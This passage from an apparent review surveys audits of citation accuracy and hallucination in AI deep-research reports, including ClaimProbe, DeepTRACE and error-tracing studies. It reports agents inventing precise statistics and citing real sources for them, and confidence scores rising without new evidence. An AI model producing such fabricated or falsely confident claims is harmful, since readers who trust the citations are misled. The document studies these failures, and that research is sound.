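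Even a small, fixed collection of sources doesn't make checking reliable. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reviewed 606 cases in which an automatic checker rejected a claim after comparing it with European guidelines on heart disease. The claim contradicted the guidelines in only 284 of them. The checker was wrong in 235 cases. Another 50 claims were correct according to another source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guidelines. A clinical expert reviewed the 62 distinct claims initially labeled as true hallucinations and confirmed 59.

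Because the researchers used a fixed collection, they could at least tell whether an unsupported claim was false or came from a source that nobody had found, which an auditor often can't do on the open web.

### ClaimProbe and stable rubric scores

Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, introduces an audit called ClaimProbe, which splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence that the agent retrieved. It measures four things:

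- Hallucination: claims that the evidence doesn't support, such as the residents' regret in the example.
- Misattribution: claims credited to the wrong source, such as the $30 million.
- Citation hygiene: how well the report handles its citations. In ordinary use, the term covers faults such as missing or unusable references.
- Recall of necessary facts: how many of the facts needed for a good answer reach the report.

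The fourth measure addresses omissions, which citation accuracy does not detect. A report could cite every claim correctly and still leave out the idle plant, even though the agent had read about it.

Wu's main finding is that strong systems can leave out key evidence and misattribute claims with little change in their rubric scores. This is plausible because a rubric criterion might require the report to discuss the risk of an idle plant. The report meets it whether the $30 million figure has the right citation, the wrong one or none, and may still meet it if the figure is missing.

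*HiEviDR-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap in reports that draw on text and images. It tested models once with RAG and once with deep research, and deep research generally did better. But many models scored well on the report as a whole and much worse on citations and individual claims. Readers therefore can't assume that a well-organized report's claims are well supported.

### ClaimWriter

Wu also built ClaimWriter, which replaces the part of a deep research system that writes the report:

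1. It extracts facts from the sources.
2. It makes an outline from the user's question and assigns the facts to its sections.
3. It drafts each section from a set of claims that are linked to their sources.

In the example, the $30 million would be linked to the treasury report before the model wrote any prose about it. An agent that adds citations after writing, as Anthropic's does, could easily cite the newspaper article instead.

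Wu put ClaimWriter into three existing deep research frameworks and changed nothing else. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, recall of necessary facts rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, and overall report quality stayed largely the same. For example, if 18% of a report's claims were hallucinated and it included 40% of the necessary facts, those shares would change to 4% to 7% and 48% to 68%, respectively.

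These gains came from changing only the writer, so the original systems must have been losing or distorting facts they had already retrieved. DRBench Pro found the same kind of loss when it compared reports with their source pages.

The result probably favors ClaimWriter somewhat, since Wu designed both the writer and the audit. ClaimWriter builds reports out of source-linked claims, the same unit that ClaimProbe scores. It would be useful to have another group audit the reports and to ask experts whether the reports are still well argued, because drafting from a list of claims could produce accurate sections with little connecting them.

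The links also make reports easier to update. When Wu changed the sources, ClaimWriter carried more of the changed facts into the revised report than the other methods tested, and at lower cost. If a new estimate doubled the cost of desalinated water, the system could find and revise only the claims that depend on that figure.

### Where facts and citations come apart

ClaimProbe audits the finished report, while *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors in three open-source systems back to the agent that introduced them. The method searches an agent's input for passages that support a given sentence. If there are none, it counts the sentence as a hallucination. Otherwise, it checks whether those passages had citations and whether the agent passed the citations on. If the agent made no error, the method repeats the test on the agent that supplied the passages.

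They applied it to 20 tasks from DeepResearch Bench. The first three numeric columns show the share of sampled outputs that contained a mistake. Citation recall is the share of the report's sentences needing a citation that were supported by one.

| System | Extracts or summaries of one document (%) | Research notes (%) | Lead agent's output (%) | Citation recall of the report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
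| AI-Q | 3.8 | 70.8 | 30.9 | 58.7 |
| MS-Agent | 0.9 | 46.6 | 16.8 | 28.5 |
| TrajectoryKit | 14.9 | 50.0 | 92.5 | 7.1 |

The agents were much more reliable with one document than with several. AI-Q's low figure is for passages copied word for word, which are hard to get wrong, but MS-Agent's 0.9% is for summaries, which it wrote with its weakest model, GPT-5 nano. Its chapter writer used the stronger GPT-5 mini and made mistakes in 61.6% of sentences, so a weak model can't be the whole explanation. Much of the difficulty seems to come from combining sources and keeping track of which one each fact came from.

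Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and most of the rest were citation errors. Some of MS-Agent's citations pointed to the system's own notes instead of the original sources. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on the small model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its lead agent often invented a precise statistic and cited a real source for it. Yet TrajectoryKit's RACE score was competitive with MS-Agent's, which supports Wu's finding about rubric scores.

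Hirsch and colleagues then tried two small changes to AI-Q. One gave the lead agent extracts from the sources instead of the research notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from 64.5% to about 70% on 50 tasks, with almost no change in RACE. The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points, so the gains in recall could be chance. The extracts also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a real improvement.

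The tracing depends on an LLM judge as well. On 50 sentences, its labels matched those of human annotators 76% of the time.

### Audits of public products

*DeepTRACE* recorded how public products responded to 303 questions on August 27, 2025. Of the questions, 168 were about debated issues, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135.

| | OpenAI (GPT-5) | YouChat | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini |
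|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sources listed | 18.3 | 57.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 | 33.2 |
| Listed sources never cited (%) | 0.0 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 32.6 | 14.5 |
| Relevant statements that no listed source supports (%) | 12.5 | 74.6 | 97.5 | 90.2 | 53.6 |
| Citation accuracy (%) | 79.1 | 72.3 | 58.0 | 62.1 | 50.3 |
| One-sided answers to debate questions (%) | 54.7 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 94.8 | 80.1 |

YouChat listed the most sources but never cited two-thirds of them, so the length of a reference list is a poor measure of how well a report is supported.

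An answer counts as one-sided if it doesn't include points both for and against. Many users would want both, but the questions were often leading, such as one that asked why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. An agent that gives only reasons it can't has answered the question as worded, although a careful researcher would probably challenge the premise. *DeepTRACE* also found that under 20% of debate answers from each product's deep research mode were both one-sided and highly confident.

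Some of *DeepTRACE*'s figures are hard to believe. It reports an average of about five citations per answer for Gemini, whereas Du and colleagues counted 111 supported citations per report for Gemini's product in 2025. The questions differed, but *DeepTRACE*'s software may also have captured only part of the reports. Perplexity averaged about six citations, of which 58% were accurate, but almost none of its relevant statements had support. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations were on statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper's text also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, not 50.3%. The ranking of OpenAI's product above the others is more believable than the exact percentages.

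Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found similar results for citations in a newer audit, *Cited but Not Verified*. They tested 14 models on 130 questions, using their own research agent. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right subject, and whether it supported the facts cited to it. Claude Opus 4.5 did best on the last check, with 76.8%. GPT-5.4's links all worked and 93.7% led to relevant pages, but only 47.7% of its citations passed the fact check. The citation for the $30 million in the example would also pass the first two checks and fail the third.

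They also varied how many tool calls two models could make. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, a reasonable guess that fits the mistakes Hirsch and colleagues found when agents combined documents. But an agent that searches more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The scoring could also contribute, because the software applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. Giving the model the same number of pages and claims each time would separate these explanations.

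Neither audit includes Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the percentages may be too low for current systems.

### Attaching confidence to claims

An agent could also warn readers which claims are doubtful. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (Yuan, Wang and Lei, April 2026) presents an agent that does this by turning a report into many short questions. A planner divides the topic into sections, and a researcher writes queries for each. A trained search model then reasons, searches and reads, updating a confidence score as it goes. The score is supposed to rise when the evidence agrees and fall when it is thin or contradictory.

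Confidence is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts $n$ answers into groups by stated confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\,\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share that are correct and $\text{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to half its answers, of which 70% are correct, and 60% confidence to the rest, of which 50% are correct. Its error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.15.

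On a deep search benchmark, the agent's normalized error was 0.34, compared with 0.36 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.39 for GPT-4o. The improvement is small, and the test doesn't show whether the confidence attached to claims in a report is calibrated. Checking that would require knowing which claims are true. The agent's reports scored 34.13 on RACE, below all seven research products in the comparison, though the system wrote them with GPT-4o, an older model.

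A recorded run shows how the score can mislead. After its first search on the investor Duan Yongping's principles, the agent's confidence was 3, on a scale that seems to go up to 10. It rose to 8 after the agent opened one of the results. But the page added no new evidence, because it returned only a headline listing three principles, which the search results had already shown word for word.

Yuan and colleagues report that their method increases users' trust. More trust is good only when the claims are trustworthy. A council member who saw a score of 8 beside a claim might not check it, and so miss that it was based on a single headline.

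### How well people and programs check claims

Expert verdicts can be an unreliable standard for judging an audit, because experts also find the work hard. In *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims whose correct verdicts the researchers already knew. Without assistance, the specialists were right only 60.8% of the time. The researchers therefore propose keeping benchmark labels, and the reasons for them, open to revision instead of treating the experts' first verdict as final.

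*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed and Banerjee, 2026) argues that the main effort in checking a report is tracing each sentence to the passage behind it, not reading the report. It proposes measuring this effort, along with how many claims have traceable evidence, whether that evidence is sound, and whether the report reveals conflicts between sources. Linking the $30 million to a specific page of the treasury report, rather than to the whole document, would make the claim much easier to check.

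*DeepTRACE*'s measures come from an earlier study in which experts tried AI search and research tools and identified 16 common failures. The measures therefore reflect problems that users noticed, but they don't cover how often readers open a citation or which errors they catch when they do. That information matters for estimating how much harm a misattribution causes.

Automatic checkers also need to be checked. Human reviewers initially found discrepancies in 71% of the units they examined from the system that Zhan and colleagues used to label errors in research runs, and the system needed three rounds of review to reach their standard. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its earlier finding that 17.0% of citations in AI survey papers could not be resolved. Much of the problem came from extracting references from PDFs, which can garble a title or identifier and make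 a real source look invented.

### What an audit can miss

Like Yu and colleagues' measures, an audit that compares a report with the retrieved evidence can't detect that the report omits a fact if none of the sources contained it. A claim that the audit finds unsupported may also be true.

Some audits therefore search for new evidence. In *DeepResearchEval*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that existing benchmarks often can't verify uncited facts. *DREAM* (2026) takes the 30 most important factual claims in a report and searches for passages that support or contradict them. It words the searches neutrally (e.g. "current inflation rate" instead of "inflation dropped to 2%") so that the results don't simply repeat the claim. This can expose false claims, but it doesn't look for facts the report omits.

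As with FACT, a citation can also pass when its source is wrong, such as a plant builder's page that understates running costs. *DRNOISE* found that one plausible but false document could mislead agents on questions they had previously answered correctly, sometimes after they had retrieved decisive evidence against it. An auditor who checked only the cited page would find that it supported the false conclusion.

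Finally, a report can make accurate claims and still draw a conclusion they don't support. It might correctly state that repairing pipes costs less per liter than desalination and that the city loses a fifth of its water to leaks, then conclude that repairs alone will meet demand in 2035, which neither fact establishes. *ReportLogic*, by Zhao, Huan and colleagues, argues that current evaluations largely overlook this kind of logical support.

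*RubricAtlas* (2026) has judges look for ten flaws, including missing steps in the reasoning, exaggerated causal claims, and conclusions that are broader or more certain than the evidence allows. For that last flaw, its two judges gave similar overall results for each agent, with a correlation of 0.91. But on individual questions, their agreement after correcting for chance was at most 0.29 for any flaw, where 1 would be perfect. Such judges may be able to identify an agent that tends to overstate its conclusions, but they can't yet tell whether a particular report does.
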